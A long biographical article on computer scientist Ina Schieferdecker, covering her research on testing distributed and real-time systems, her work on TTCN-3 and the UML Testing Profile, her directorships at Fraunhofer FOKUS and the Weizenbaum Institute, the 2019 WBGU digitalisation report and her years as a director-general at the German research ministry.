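# Ina Schieferdecker's career, from software testing to German research policy

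## Education, doctorate and research on software testing, 1985–2014

Ina Schieferdecker is a German computer scientist known for her work on software testing. She is now an independent researcher and an honorary professor at the Technische Universität Berlin (TU Berlin). She co-directed Fraunhofer FOKUS, the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin, from 2015 to 2019, and was a founding director of the Weizenbaum Institute, which studies the digital transformation of society. From October 2019 to June 2023, she was a director-general, the head of a directorate, at the German Federal Ministry of Education and Research. Before these posts, she spent two decades on technical work, mostly on how to test software that runs on many machines at once.

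### Why distributed systems are hard to test

A distributed system is software whose parts run on several machines and cooperate by exchanging messages. A telephone network is one example, and a cash machine connected to a bank's computer is another. To test an ordinary program, an engineer supplies an input and compares the output with the expected one. In a distributed system, messages may arrive late, out of order or not at all, and the software has to cope with each case. Two runs with identical inputs can therefore proceed differently and both be correct, and a test can miss a fault that appears only in some runs. Suppose two machines each send a message to a third, which handles them properly in one order but crashes in the other. An engineer could run the same test a hundred times without triggering the crash and release the software with the fault still in it.

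Observation is also difficult because a tester at one machine sees only the messages that pass there. A second tester at another machine produces a separate log, and nobody can reliably merge the two logs without a common clock. The testers may also not know whose turn it is to send. If the second should send only after the first has received an answer, an extra message has to pass between them.

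*Test Architectures for Testing Distributed Systems*, by Ulrich, Zimmerer and Chrobok-Diening at Siemens, describes two ways to build the tester. One is a single global tester with total control over the system. The other is a set of tester components that run concurrently and coordinate to keep a correct overall view. Schieferdecker worked on the second kind. In *Test Architectures for Distributed Systems* (1998), Walter, Schieferdecker and Grabowski started from the established framework for conformance testing, which checks whether an implementation behaves as its specification or standard requires. That framework concentrated on implementations of a protocol, the rules by which machines exchange messages. They argued that many real systems spread their functions over several machines, and that an engineer can judge the correctness of such a system only by testing the whole. They therefore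 proposed a generic architecture in which the test system is itself distributed, with components whose connections can change during a test. They meant it for performance and interoperability tests as well as conformance tests.

### Diploma and doctorate

Schieferdecker worked on simulation and proof before she turned to testing. She studied mathematical computer science at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin from 1985 to 1990. *Curriculum vitæ of Ina K. Schieferdecker* lists her diploma thesis as *The Simulation Data Base*. Joachim Fischer supervised the thesis, which concerned a tool for analysing prototypes of systems specified in terms of states. After another year of research at Humboldt, she moved to TU Berlin, where Adam Wolisz and Radu Popescu-Zeletin supervised her doctorate.

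In her doctoral thesis, *Performance-Oriented Specification of Communication Protocols and Verification of Deterministic Bounds*, Schieferdecker (1994) extended LOTOS, a standardised language for specifying protocols. LOTOS describes a protocol as an algebraic expression, made up of actions joined by operators for sequence, choice and parallel execution. An engineer can use it to state that a reply follows a request, but not that the reply follows within 50 milliseconds. Faster networks and new services had created a pressing need to specify such limits. The extended language, LOTOTIS, attaches quantities to time, parallelism and nondeterminism (the points at which a protocol may go one way or another). It also provides for monitoring a system as it runs.

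Adding times to a specification makes it possible to prove bounds on service quality. Schieferdecker sought deterministic bounds, which hold in every possible run rather than on average or nearly always. She wrote the requirements in a real-time temporal logic, a notation for stating which events must follow which, and how soon.

A small calculation, invented here as an illustration, shows the difference. A sender needs at most 2 milliseconds to put a message on the line, the network at most 10 to carry it, and the receiver at most 3 to process it. If nothing goes wrong, the message is through after at most 2 + 10 + 3 = 15 milliseconds. Now let the network lose the first copy but never the second, and let the sender start again 30 milliseconds after the first copy went out. The worst case becomes 2 + 30 + 2 + 10 + 3 = 47 milliseconds. A requirement of delivery within 50 milliseconds therefore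 holds in every run:

always (send → delivered within 50 ms)

A requirement of 40 milliseconds fails, and the run with the lost copy is the counterexample, with a delay of 47 milliseconds. The mean delay doesn't reveal this worst case, since it is only 15.32 milliseconds if the network loses one first copy in a hundred and every step takes its maximum time. If the network could lose any number of copies in a row, the delay would have no finite bound.

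Anyone can do this on paper for four or five steps, but real protocols have far more, with many possible interleavings. Schieferdecker supplied decision procedures, which are algorithms that determine whether a protocol meets a given bound. They require the specification to have finitely many states, but it can contain loops, so a protocol may return to its starting state after every message. Before finishing the thesis, she had worked on the problem with her supervisor in a technical report, *Verifying Performance Bounds of Communication Protocols* (Schieferdecker and Wolisz, 1993).

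Sources differ slightly on the title and date of Schieferdecker's doctorate. Her CV lists a Dr.-Ing., the German doctorate in engineering, and doctoral study from September 1991 to September 1993. Her entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, *Ina Kathrin Schieferdecker*, lists a Dr. rer. nat., a doctorate in the natural sciences, and the year 1994. TU Berlin's literature database dates the thesis to November 1994, so she may have finished her studies in 1993 and completed the degree in 1994. Fraunhofer FOKUS and the Freie Universität Berlin both use Dr.-Ing.

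### TTCN-3, a language for tests

In October 1993 Schieferdecker joined FOKUS as a researcher, and from 1996 she headed its competence centre for testing, interoperability and performance. Her main subject had shifted from proof to testing. Unlike a proof, which concerns a specification, a test runs against the actual product, including any mistakes its programmers made. According to her CV, she was also a TTCN-3 expert at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, from December 1998 until February 2014.

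TTCN-3, the Testing and Test Control Notation version 3, is a standardised language for writing automated tests. An engineer specifies which messages to send and which replies to accept, and other software carries the messages over a cable or radio link. The same test can then run against products from different manufacturers.

Every test runs on one or more test components, small programs that execute in parallel. A main component starts first and can create others, so a test of a telephone conference might use one component per caller. Components communicate through ports, which queue incoming messages until the test handles them. Some ports link components to one another so they can coordinate, and others connect them to the system under test.

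Templates describe the content of messages. A template for a bank's reply might fix the request number at 7 and the status at "ok" while leaving the balance open, since the engineer writing the test may not know the balance in advance. A template can also prescribe a range or a list of permitted values. Timers limit how long a test waits. Because the tester cannot know what will happen next, the language has a construct for alternatives, which lists possible events and the steps to take if each occurs. The result of a test is a verdict, which starts as "none" and can become pass, inconclusive, fail or error. Each component keeps its own verdict and can only make it worse, so a component that has recorded a failure cannot go back to a pass. If one component fails, the test as a whole cannot pass.

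A short test for the bank's reply shows these elements together. The component has a port called `p`, a timer called `t`, and templates for the request and the reply:

```
p.send(request);
t.start(2.0);
alt {
  [] p.receive(reply) { t.stop; setverdict(pass); }
  [] p.receive        { t.stop; setverdict(fail); }
  [] t.timeout        { setverdict(fail); }
}
```

The component sends the request, starts a two-second timer and waits at the alternatives. If a reply that fits the template arrives after 0.4 seconds, the first branch stops the timer and sets the verdict to pass. A reply with the wrong request number does not fit, so the second branch, which accepts any message, takes it from the queue and sets the verdict to fail. If nothing arrives within the two seconds, the third branch also sets the verdict to fail. If the network between tester and bank is known to lose messages sometimes, an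 engineer might prefer "inconclusive" in the third branch, since a missing reply would not prove the bank's software at fault.

Without the second branch, a wrong message would stay at the head of the queue and block everything behind it. The test would then wait until the timer ran out, even if the correct reply arrived next. The branch is easy to leave out by mistake because it looks superfluous.

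A test written in TTCN-3 cannot communicate with a real device by itself, so two further parts of the standard define the necessary interfaces. The TTCN-3 runtime interface links the compiled test to the system under test and to the timers of the computer running it. The control interfaces link the test to the software that starts and stops tests, keeps logs, manages components and translates between abstract messages and the transmitted bits. Because these interfaces are standardized, a laboratory can change its compiler without rewriting all of its adapters.

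Schieferdecker was ETSI's rapporteur for the core language of TTCN-3 and for both sets of interfaces. A rapporteur gathers requests for changes to a document, keeps the draft consistent and prepares it for approval. Her role was central, but experts from companies and institutes wrote the standard together over many years. ETSI's members vote on each edition, as they did when ETSI (2025) put version 4.17.1 of the core language to them in July 2025.

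ETSI has continued to update TTCN-3 since her term ended. Its *TTCN-3 standards* page lists editions of the core language and both interfaces from 2022 to 2024. In ETSI's *Community News* (2025), the maintainers concede that even small corrections require changes in many places, and that users find the explanation of one feature scattered over several documents. They have held open meetings since September 2024 to prepare the first new major release since 2009. The contacts for that work, Jens Grabowski and Axel Rennoch, both wrote papers on testing with Schieferdecker.

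### Testing against the clock

The test in the worked example can pass a reply that arrives too late. At the alternatives, a TTCN-3 component takes a snapshot of queues and timers instead of watching its port continuously. It goes down the list of branches and takes another snapshot if none applies. If the timer expires at 2.00 seconds, the reply arrives at 2.01, and the component takes its next snapshot at 2.02, that snapshot contains both events. The test then passes because the reply comes first in the list. A delay of ten milliseconds doesn't matter to someone waiting for an account balance, but in an airbag's control unit it can determine whether the airbag works.

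Schieferdecker took this up with her doctoral students Jürgen Großmann and Diana Serbanescu in the 2009 paper "Testing Embedded Real-Time Systems with TTCN-3". An embedded system is a computer built into a device such as a car or a machine tool, and a real-time system has to respond by a deadline. The paper extended the language so that a test can read, store and compare times. A test can record when a message left and when the answer reached the port, and base its verdict on the difference, regardless of when the component reads its queue. It can also wait for an exact moment before it sends, so that an engineer can check how a device reacts to a signal that comes slightly early or late. ETSI maintains constructs of this kind in a separate extension for performance and real-time testing, so engineers who have no deadlines to check can do without them.

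In a sense, this went back to the subject of her thesis, in which she had proved from a specification that a delay could never exceed a limit. A timed test measures the delay on the finished product, but only during the test runs.

### The UML Testing Profile and model-based testing

TTCN-3 suited testing specialists, but software designers increasingly drew their systems in UML, the Unified Modeling Language, a standard set of diagrams for the structure and behaviour of software. *The UML 2.0 Testing Profile*, which Schieferdecker wrote with Baker, Dai and four others, said that testing often took more than half of the effort in developing a system. It attributed part of the problem to designers, developers and testers using different languages and tools and having difficulty exchanging documents.

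UML had few features for describing tests. In June 2001 the Object Management Group (OMG), the industry consortium responsible for UML, asked for proposals for a testing profile, an extension that would give UML a vocabulary for tests. IBM, Ericsson, Motorola, Rational, Softeam, Telelogic and FOKUS formed a consortium to write one. According to her CV, Schieferdecker initiated and headed it. The OMG adopted the profile in June 2003, according to *UML-Based Testing of Roaming with Bluetooth Devices* by Dai, Grabowski and colleagues.

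In *The UML 2.0 Testing Profile and Its Relation to TTCN-3* (2003), Schieferdecker, Dai and colleagues explained the profile's design while it was still being developed. They had first hoped to adopt TTCN-3's graphical format unchanged, but found that software testing and the fit with UML required something more general. The profile groups its terms into test architecture (the test components and their connections to the system under test), test data (the values that pass between them) and test behaviour (the sequence of actions and observations). Several changes from TTCN-3 went beyond notation. The profile introduced an arbiter, a component that only determines the overall verdict, so that an engineer can reuse the same behaviour for a different kind of test by replacing only the arbiter. It also let a test describe its inputs as a set of values, whereas earlier practice had required an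 exact value for everything the tester sent.

Their example was a cash machine. One test component stands in for the machine's hardware and another for the bank. The test authorises a card, selects a withdrawal and requests an amount, which the diagram specifies only as less than the account balance. The verdict is pass if the machine debits the account, delivers the money and displays "Take cash". If it displays "Take money" instead, a default rule makes the verdict inconclusive, because the customer has the money and the wording may only differ between versions.

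In model-based testing, software derives test cases from a formal or graphical model of how a system should behave, so a person no longer has to think of each test and draw it. Given a diagram of the cash machine's states, a program can search for paths through it, for example until the paths cover every transition. One path ends with the machine paying out money, another with a rejected PIN, and a third with a request for more than the balance.

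A simple generator can produce tests without end, because a withdrawal can be for any amount and a customer can mistype, cancel and start again indefinitely. Schieferdecker and colleagues admitted in 2003 that industry did not widely use any of the existing methods for large applications. They blamed the difficulty of choosing which tests to generate, and the fact that companies often had no formal specification to generate them from. They proposed letting developers annotate the UML model they were already drawing, and restricting the number of tests from the start. This is a sensible compromise, but the result depends on the developer's judgement about what is worth testing, and a developer who has overlooked a case in the design may well overlook it again in the annotations.

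Two years later, *From U2TP Models to Executable Tests with TTCN-3* (Zander, Dai and colleagues, 2005), again co-authored by Schieferdecker, connected the two standards. Its transformation rules automatically turn diagrams drawn with the testing profile into TTCN-3 programs that can be run against the finished system.

### Professorships, a company and awards

She also taught at TU Berlin, as a lecturer from 1995 and as professor for the design and testing of communication-based systems from November 2003 to May 2011. At FOKUS she led a second competence centre, for modelling and testing, from 2005 until the end of 2013. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists sixteen doctoral students of hers who finished between 2005 and 2014, including three who co-wrote the 2005 paper: Justyna Zander, Zhen Ru Dai and George Din.

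In May 2011 she moved to the Freie Universität Berlin as professor for model-driven engineering and quality assurance. Her CV gives December 2014 as the end of this appointment, while FU Berlin's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Ina Schieferdecker* (2018) lists her as head of the research group until September 2015, some months into her directorship at FOKUS.

In September 2000 she co-founded Testing Technologies to sell the technology, and according to her CV she was its chief executive until December 2006. Manufacturers can use a language such as TTCN-3 only if somebody supplies the compiler, the editor and the adapters. The company's main product, TTworkbench, was a platform for automated testing. On 30 March 2016 the British test-equipment maker Spirent (2016) announced that it had acquired the firm, by then led by Theofanis Vassiliou-Gioles, and named the car industry and networked devices as target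 markets. Spirent promised to continue TTworkbench and to integrate it with its own laboratory software. Spirent has since become part of the American company Keysight, as Spirent Federal reports.

Her awards reflect the same mix of theory, standards and industrial projects. She received the Joachim Tiburtius Award from the Senate of Berlin in 1991 for her diploma thesis, and the Alfried Krupp prize for young university teachers in 2004. Other awards were for joint European projects, including a EUREKA Innovation Award in 2016 for DIAMONDS, which applied model-based testing to security. In April 2019 the IEEE's conference on software testing, ICST, gave its Most Influential Paper Award to the paper on embedded real-time systems. The dates and details of these four awards come from her CV.

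Schieferdecker received the German Award for Software Quality, worth 5,000 euros, in October 2021. The jury, quoted in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *German Award for Software Quality 2021 goes to Ina Schieferdecker* (2021), singled out her contributions to TTCN-3 and to performance and safety testing, and credited her with initiating the UML Testing Profile. The software-quality association ASQF, the German Testing Board and the testing group of the German Informatics Society give the prize jointly. She had been a member of all three, and president of the ASQF until 2019, so the jury knew her work at first hand but also had close ties to her.

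## Leading Fraunhofer FOKUS and co-founding the Weizenbaum Institute, 2015–2019

On 1 January 2015, after more than twenty years at Fraunhofer FOKUS, Schieferdecker became one of its two directors. The institute belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's main organisation for applied research, and works on communication networks and the software that depends on them. Its subjects at the time included networked transport, online public administration and access to information (EuropaWire, 2015).

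The other director, Manfred Hauswirth, had become executive director three months earlier, succeeding Radu Popescu-Zeletin, one of Schieferdecker's doctoral supervisors. Some later biographies, such as the Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Prof. Dr. Ina Schieferdecker*, say she "headed" the institute. The title in her CV, "Co-Director", is more exact, since she and Hauswirth led it together and he held the senior post.

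When she took office, Schieferdecker said that cities and industry needed dependable infrastructure as they became more digital. She wanted to contribute her field, quality assurance for complex distributed systems, and to make urban infrastructure more resilient. Two projects from her directorship are examples of this work, one on public data across Europe and one on data in German cities.

### A data portal for Europe

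Open data is information that public bodies collect or pay for and that anyone may use, change and share. European governments were already publishing a good deal of it in 2015, but each had its own website and its own way of describing the data, so someone who wanted to compare air quality in ten countries first had to find ten websites.

In February 2015, the European Commission chose a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini, and including FOKUS, to create a single point of access to open data from across Europe, according to Capgemini's *European Commission awards the deployment of the pan-European Open Data Portal* (2015). FOKUS handled the data repository and the "harvesting" of existing sources, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *European Data Portal*.

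A harvester is a program that regularly visits the national portals, collects their descriptions of datasets and adds them to the central collection. The datasets can stay where they are, because the European portal only needs a description and a link. A German office may label a dataset "Luftqualität" and an Irish one "air quality", so a word search for either term misses the other. FOKUS therefore used linked data, a technique that gives each subject, place or publisher its own identifier on the web. If both descriptions point to the same identifier, one search finds both datasets. The method still depends on the national offices to write the descriptions.

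By March 2018 the portal covered 73 catalogues from 34 countries, with nearly 800,000 datasets. The Commission then renewed the consortium's contract for three years, and FOKUS continued to develop the harvester and the central register, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Berlin researchers to develop core components of the European Data Portal* (2018). Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Data.Europa.EU goes online* reports that the same technology later went into the portal's successor. Matthias Flügge, who directed the institute's unit for digital public services, spoke for the project in 2018. Schieferdecker shared responsibility for the institute, but these accounts do not credit her with the design.

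### Urban data spaces

Her part in the second project is clearer. She is the first-named author of *Urbane Datenräume* (Schieferdecker, Bruns and colleagues, 2018), a study that three Fraunhofer institutes wrote for the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF). Flügge is among the co-authors. The study examined how a city's authorities, companies and residents could exchange data.

Open data covers only part of what a city needs. The rest includes data that companies sell and data that organisations keep for internal use. A council planning roadworks, for example, has its own street register but may also need a map of gas pipes from the local utility and traffic figures from a mobile phone company. The utility may not want to publish the position of its pipes, and data protection law restricts what anyone can do with data on people's movements. An urban data space is meant to let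 the holders of such data share it under agreed rules, without putting it on an open portal, while they keep control over who uses it and for what.

The team surveyed Bonn, Dortmund, Emden and Cologne with a questionnaire on technology, strategy, economics and law. In each city it recorded which data existed, who worked with whom and whether the computer systems could exchange data. According to the European Data Portal's *Urban data space*, the team analysed the availability, accessibility and quality of open urban data. Three of the four cities are in North Rhine-Westphalia, so the survey is weak evidence about the rest of Germany.

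The study also compared four pricing models for a city's data (free, a flat rate, one price per service and a price list) and combinations of them. Its technical work was based on DIN SPEC 91357, a German specification for "open urban platforms". A chapter on sustainability covered the use of a city's data to plan infrastructure and to monitor progress towards the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that governments adopted in 2015 for matters such as poverty, health and climate. The ministry's unit for sustainability, climate and energy had commissioned the study. The same team followed it with a guide, *Handreichung zur Studie »Urbane Datenräume«* (Schieferdecker, Bruns and colleagues, 2019).

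According to her CV, Schieferdecker was also spokesperson of the Smart City Network Berlin from December 2016 to May 2019 and sat on the board of the Technologiestiftung Berlin, the city's technology foundation, from May 2018 to September 2019. It also lists her as a member, from November 2018, of the High-Tech Forum, which advises the federal government on research and innovation.

### Quality engineering at TU Berlin

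From January 2016 to September 2019 she held the chair in Quality Engineering of Open Distributed Systems at TU Berlin. A distributed system is open if new parts can join it through published interfaces, so that no single company controls the whole. Urban data platforms are an example, and ICLEI's 2018 conference biography, *Ina Schieferdecker*, lists them among her research interests, along with critical infrastructure, security and certification.

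Testers look for faults in software that programmers have already built. Quality engineering starts earlier, when engineers turn a goal such as reliability into a measurable requirement, and continues after release, when they monitor the system in use.

Suppose a travel app relies on a bus operator, a map provider and a payment company, and each of their services works 99 percent of the time. If failures are independent, all three services work at once only 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 97.0 percent of the time. The app is then down for about 260 hours a year, even though every supplier has met its target and would pass a test of it. An engineer who calculates this during design can ask for a second copy of each service. Both copies of a service are down together only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, which cuts the app's downtime to less than three hours a year.

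This assumes that the copies fail independently. Two copies in the same building can go down in the same power cut, so somebody has to test the system by switching off the power and seeing what happens.

### The German Internet Institute

Schieferdecker's work now extended beyond engineering. The federal government had decided in its Digital Agenda 2014–2017 to set up a public institute for research on the internet and society, and the BMBF called for proposals in September 2015, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Jahresbericht 2017/18*. Consortia from several federal states competed. On 23 May 2017 the ministry announced that the one from Berlin and Brandenburg had won, as Freie Universität Berlin's *German Internet Institute* (2017) reported.

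The Wissenschaftsrat (2024), the council that advises Germany's governments on science policy, lists seven partners:

- Freie Universität Berlin
- Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin
- Technische Universität Berlin
- Universität der Künste Berlin, the city's university of the arts
- Universität Potsdam
- Fraunhofer FOKUS
- the WZB Berlin Social Science Center

Schieferdecker worked for two of them, FOKUS and TU Berlin.

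The ministry promised up to 50 million euros for the first five years, according to Brain City Berlin's *German Internet Institute opens in Berlin*. The BMBF's *Evaluierungsbericht Weizenbaum-Institut* states that the ministry could extend its funding to ten years in total, with evaluations along the way. The institute was founded on 21 September 2017 and named after Joseph Weizenbaum, the Berlin-born computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and became a critic of his own field.

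The research programme covered the ethical, legal, economic and social sides of digitalisation, the spread of digital technology through work and everyday life. Its stated aim, according to the Berlin University Alliance (2017), was to find ways to secure participation and democratic autonomy. The consortium wanted lawyers, economists and social scientists to work with computer scientists and designers from the start, and it put people from different disciplines into each of its roughly twenty research groups. This mix suits a subject such as automated loan decisions, where a lawyer can say what explanation a rejected applicant should receive and a computer scientist can say whether the software can produce it.

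Schieferdecker was a founding director until September 2019. Her CV lists her as "Co-Founding Director" and Our World's *Ina Schieferdecker* lists her as "Co-Director", so she shared this post too. The institute has outlasted its start-up funding. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Forschung für die vernetzte Gesellschaft*, the Wissenschaftsrat evaluated it positively in April 2024, and the federal research ministry and the State of Berlin now fund it. The evaluation came more than four years after she left, and it is better evidence that the original plan was sound than of how much she contributed to it.

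### The WBGU and its 2019 report

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) has advised the federal government on environment and development since 1992. The environment and research ministries choose its nine members, all professors, for four-year terms. The members assess other scientists' findings rather than doing their own modelling, and publish a large report about every two years.

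Schieferdecker joined the WBGU in 2016. The list of members in its report *Towards Our Common Digital Future* (2019) shows that she was a full member of the council and one of the report's nine lead authors, although her CV describes her as "Research Member on Flagship Report". She was the only one of the nine whose listed post was in computing. The others came from fields such as law, economics, geography, psychology and climate research. The report also had sixteen co-authors, and its arguments are the council's, not hers alone.

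The one account of what she contributed comes from Maja Göpel, the council's secretary-general, who told a parliamentary committee in November 2019 that Schieferdecker had shown her colleagues how little sustainability counted in research funding. Funders rarely asked applicants what their technology was supposed to do for the environment. The council took up this point in its recommendations and called for public and private technology research to consider ethics and sustainability systematically.

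On 11 April 2019 the council handed the report to the research minister, Anja Karliczek, and the environment minister, Svenja Schulze. Schieferdecker and Sabine Schlacke, one of the council's two chairs, presented it to the press. Schieferdecker said developers had to consider sustainability from the very beginning, "just like IT security or usability", according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *WBGU report* (2019). This applies quality engineering to the environment by making energy use a requirement that engineers set before they build.

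#### The argument

The council argued that governments can and must steer digitalisation, which people often describe as an upheaval to which society has to adapt. Left to itself, digitalisation acts as a "fire accelerant" for trends that already do damage, such as the overuse of natural resources and growing inequality. Companies had so far used digital technology mainly for growth, convenience and entertainment, and two decades of digitalisation had not separated prosperity from emissions.

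More efficient technology can fail to save resources because it makes consumption cheaper, which economists call a rebound effect. If better route planning cuts the fuel a van needs per delivery by 30 percent, and lower prices then lead customers to order 50 percent more, fuel use rises to 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times its original level. The council proposed putting a price on environmental damage and using digital monitoring to establish who causes how much. If a fuel tax held the growth in orders to 20 percent, fuel use would fall to 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 times its original level.

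The council grouped the changes it expected into three "Dynamics", which overlap in time. The first and most immediate is the use of digital technology to reach the SDGs by 2030. The second is change in society itself, including job losses to automation, the power of a few large companies and the surveillance that digital tools enable in authoritarian states. The third and most distant is the future of human beings, as people merge more closely with machines or try to enhance their abilities.

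#### Artificial intelligence

AI appears in all three. The council saw it as a useful tool in the near term, for instance for finding waste in supply chains and production. It was more worried about automated decisions. In scoring, software reduces a person's behaviour to a number, and an insurer or a police force may act on that number without the person's knowledge. The council wanted people to have a right to a reasoned justification of such decisions, and humans to keep the final say in automated systems that matter to society.

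The council also discussed machines that might one day be conscious. It thought a worldwide moratorium on research into such systems would be the intuitively reasonable response, but doubted that anybody could enforce one, since a well-guarded laboratory might already be trying to build them. It therefore recommended at least debating the alternative, in which humans and machines develop together. The council called these passages "mind games" and conceded that many experts outside Silicon Valley found the idea absurd. The passages are much more speculative than the report's chapters on energy or farming, and not every reader discussed them. *En route to a digital future*, Balk's summary of the report for a development magazine, describes only two Dynamics and leaves out the future of the human being.

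#### Recommendations

Besides environmental pricing, the council wanted the state to treat digital services as it treats roads and water. It wanted public bodies to guarantee access to them and to maintain "digital commons", collections of data and knowledge open to everyone. Schlacke later explained that Germany could extend the rules in the EU's existing directive on reusing public-sector information to data held by companies, with exceptions for personal data and trade secrets. A carmaker, for example, might have to share what its vehicles record about traffic.

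The WBGU's *Towards our Common Digital Future* includes among its core recommendations a United Nations summit on digitalisation and sustainability in 2022, thirty years after the Rio conference on environment and development. The WBGU drafted a charter for the summit to adopt and also proposed a binding UN convention on privacy. It hoped that Germany would use its presidency of the EU Council in 2020 to promote an alternative to the market-led American model and the state-led Chinese one, and published a separate paper on this, *A European Way to our Common Digital Future*.

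#### Questions in parliament

The environment committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, questioned Göpel and the two chairs on 13 November 2019. The verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2019), shows that members from left to right raised concerns about digitalisation's use of energy and resources. Marie-Luise Dött of the Christian Democrats pointed to the electricity that data centres use and to raw materials from countries with child labour. Ralph Lenkert of the Left Party said that digitalisation seemed to him to consume more resources overall, and asked how that was supposed to change. Rainer Kraft of the far-right AfD thought the experts contradicted each other, because one asked for more digital technology and another warned of its energy demand, and he asked how much electricity their transformed society would need.

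Dirk Messner, the other chair, replied that digitalisation could help the climate only if all energy came from renewable sources, and would otherwise amplify the effects of fossil fuels. His answer resolves the contradiction Kraft saw, but makes the benefits depend on an energy transition that digital technology cannot bring about by itself. Messner added that recycling and careful use of materials would also need incentives and regulation.

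Schlacke's larger concession was that the science did not fully support the council's goal-by-goal assessment of whether digitalisation was likely to help or hinder the SDGs, because nobody had attempted one before. The members had argued at length over whether they could publish it. The report also openly describes the gaps in the research, so its ratings of individual goals are best read as informed first guesses.

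Bettina Hoffmann of the Greens said the government's AI strategy contained little or nothing on sustainability. Schieferdecker had by then left the council for the research ministry, and Göpel told the committee she looked forward to seeing what would come of it there.

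## Director-general at the Federal Ministry of Education and Research, 2019–2023

Schieferdecker had moved to the ministry in October 2019, a few weeks before the parliamentary hearing, and she stayed until June 2023. She gave up both directorships and her chair at TU Berlin to take the post, as the WBGU announced when she left the council. The months come from her CV. Her website gives the same years, and a 2022 conference page of the Gesellschaft für Informatik lists her as in office.

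Schieferdecker served under Anja Karliczek, a Christian Democrat, and then under Bettina Stark-Watzinger of the liberal FDP, who took over on 8 December 2021, according to BMBF's *Bettina Stark-Watzinger wants to move quickly on project launch*. Directors-general are "political" civil servants, whom a new government can send into temporary retirement, as the FDP's parliamentary group, the FDP-Fraktion (2021), explained a few months before the handover. Schieferdecker stayed on under Stark-Watzinger for another year and a half.

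### What a director-general does

A minister sets a ministry's political direction, represents it in cabinet and answers for it in parliament. State secretaries rank next. Under Stark-Watzinger, BMBF's *Political Staff* lists two parliamentary state secretaries, who support the minister politically, and two permanent ones, who manage the officials. A director-general heads one of the directorates below them and turns political aims into funding programmes. If a minister wants a German quantum computer, the directorate works out whether to pay for one design or several, what applicants must demonstrate and how long they have. The director-general can settle much of this, but the minister can overrule her, parliament votes on the budget, and the cabinet adopts strategies that involve several ministries.

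Schieferdecker's directorate covered quantum technologies, materials, microelectronics, communications, software and AI. It also handled research on the future of work and of "value creation" (how companies produce goods and services), according to a profile of her by Bayern Innovativ, Bavaria's innovation agency.

The directorate's name changed from "Research for Digitisation and Innovation" to "Research for Technological Sovereignty and Innovation". Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to understand, develop and use key technologies without one-sided dependence on others. The new name therefore included a reason for funding the research as well as a description of the field. The directorate kept this name after Schieferdecker left, and Alexandra-Gwyn Paetz has led it since August 2025 at what is now the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space, according to Bayern Innovativ's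 *Dr. Alexandra-Gwyn Paetz*.

### Programmes for AI, chips and quantum computers

The federal government had adopted an AI strategy in November 2018, before Schieferdecker arrived, with a budget of 3 billion euros up to 2025. A Bundestag paper records that the cabinet approved an update in December 2020 and raised the total to 5 billion euros, partly in response to the pandemic. The increase came from the government's economic stimulus package, according to eco (2020), the internet industry association.

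Several ministries shared responsibility for the strategy, so this was not her directorate's budget. The research ministry's part included six AI centres: the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and five university centres, among them BIFOLD in Berlin, which works on machine learning and large data sets. According to the science news service idw, the ministry had planned to give the centres 64 million euros in total for 2019 to 2022 and doubled this to 128 million, or about 32 million a year.

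The government also promised 100 new AI professorships, an increase of about half over the 192 Germany had in February 2019. It reported both the professorships and the doubled funding on 18 November 2019, in Schieferdecker's second month in the post (Bundesregierung, 2019). She could influence how the ministry carried out these plans, but she can hardly have originated them.

Bitkom (2020), the digital industry's association, welcomed the update as a signal but complained that it lacked clear priorities. Its president, Achim Berg, said the many projects had no clear targets, so nobody could later measure their success or correct their course. The complaint is fair even where the government did set a number, such as a hundred professorships, because the number of professorships is a poor measure of the quality of the research.

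The ministry ran a microelectronics framework programme for 2021 to 2024, subtitled "Trustworthy and sustainable. For Germany and Europe." The government told the Bundestag that German prosperity depended on electronics and that processors are in effect the brain in which AI runs. It defined technological sovereignty as the aspiration and ability to help shape key technologies. The word "sustainable" fits the point Schieferdecker had made to her colleagues on the WBGU about research funding, but that doesn't establish that she chose it.

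Karliczek set a bolder aim for the quantum programme, saying in a speech on the German government's website that Germany wanted to build a competitive quantum computer within five years. Such a machine calculates with quantum states and could solve some problems far faster than an ordinary computer. This was the minister's target, and it is weak evidence of what her officials considered realistic.

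In 2021 the ministry set out its general approach in a paper, *Technologisch souverän die Zukunft gestalten* ("Shaping the future with technological sovereignty"). idw reported that the Leibniz Association, a group of publicly funded research institutes, based the themes of a new strategy forum on the paper. This shows that the ministry's vocabulary spread, though the institutes had good reason to adopt their funder's terms.

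Late that year the ministry appointed an independent Council for Technological Sovereignty to advise it. BMBF's *Technological Sovereignty* also lists support for start-ups and for scientists who help write technical standards. Schieferdecker had worked on standardisation at ETSI for fifteen years.

### Ability, not autarky

The fullest account of Schieferdecker's own views from these years is *Technological Sovereignty as Ability, not Autarky*, an article she wrote with Christoph March, an economist at the ministry and the University of Bamberg. March and Schieferdecker (2021) asked what governments should mean by technological sovereignty, which some critics equated with autarky, or complete self-sufficiency. They released the article as a working paper in June 2021, and the *International Studies Review* published it in 2023. They wrote that the views were their own and not necessarily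 the ministry's.

March and Schieferdecker begin with political sovereignty. By the usual definition, a state is sovereign if it has final authority at home and nobody outside controls it. Many legal scholars think a state either is sovereign or is not, but March and Schieferdecker treat sovereignty as a matter of degree, because a government can have full legal authority and lack the knowledge to use it. For example, a state can make a valid law that forbids telephone networks to pass customers' data to foreign intelligence services, but if nobody in the country can examine the network equipment, the state cannot tell whether anyone is breaking that law.

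March and Schieferdecker define technological sovereignty as a society's ability to decide for itself how it develops and uses the technologies that affect its political and economic sovereignty. This requires people who can identify, understand, assess, develop, advance, produce, use and incorporate such technologies. They focus mainly on key technologies that many industries depend on, such as microelectronics, AI, new materials and quantum technology.

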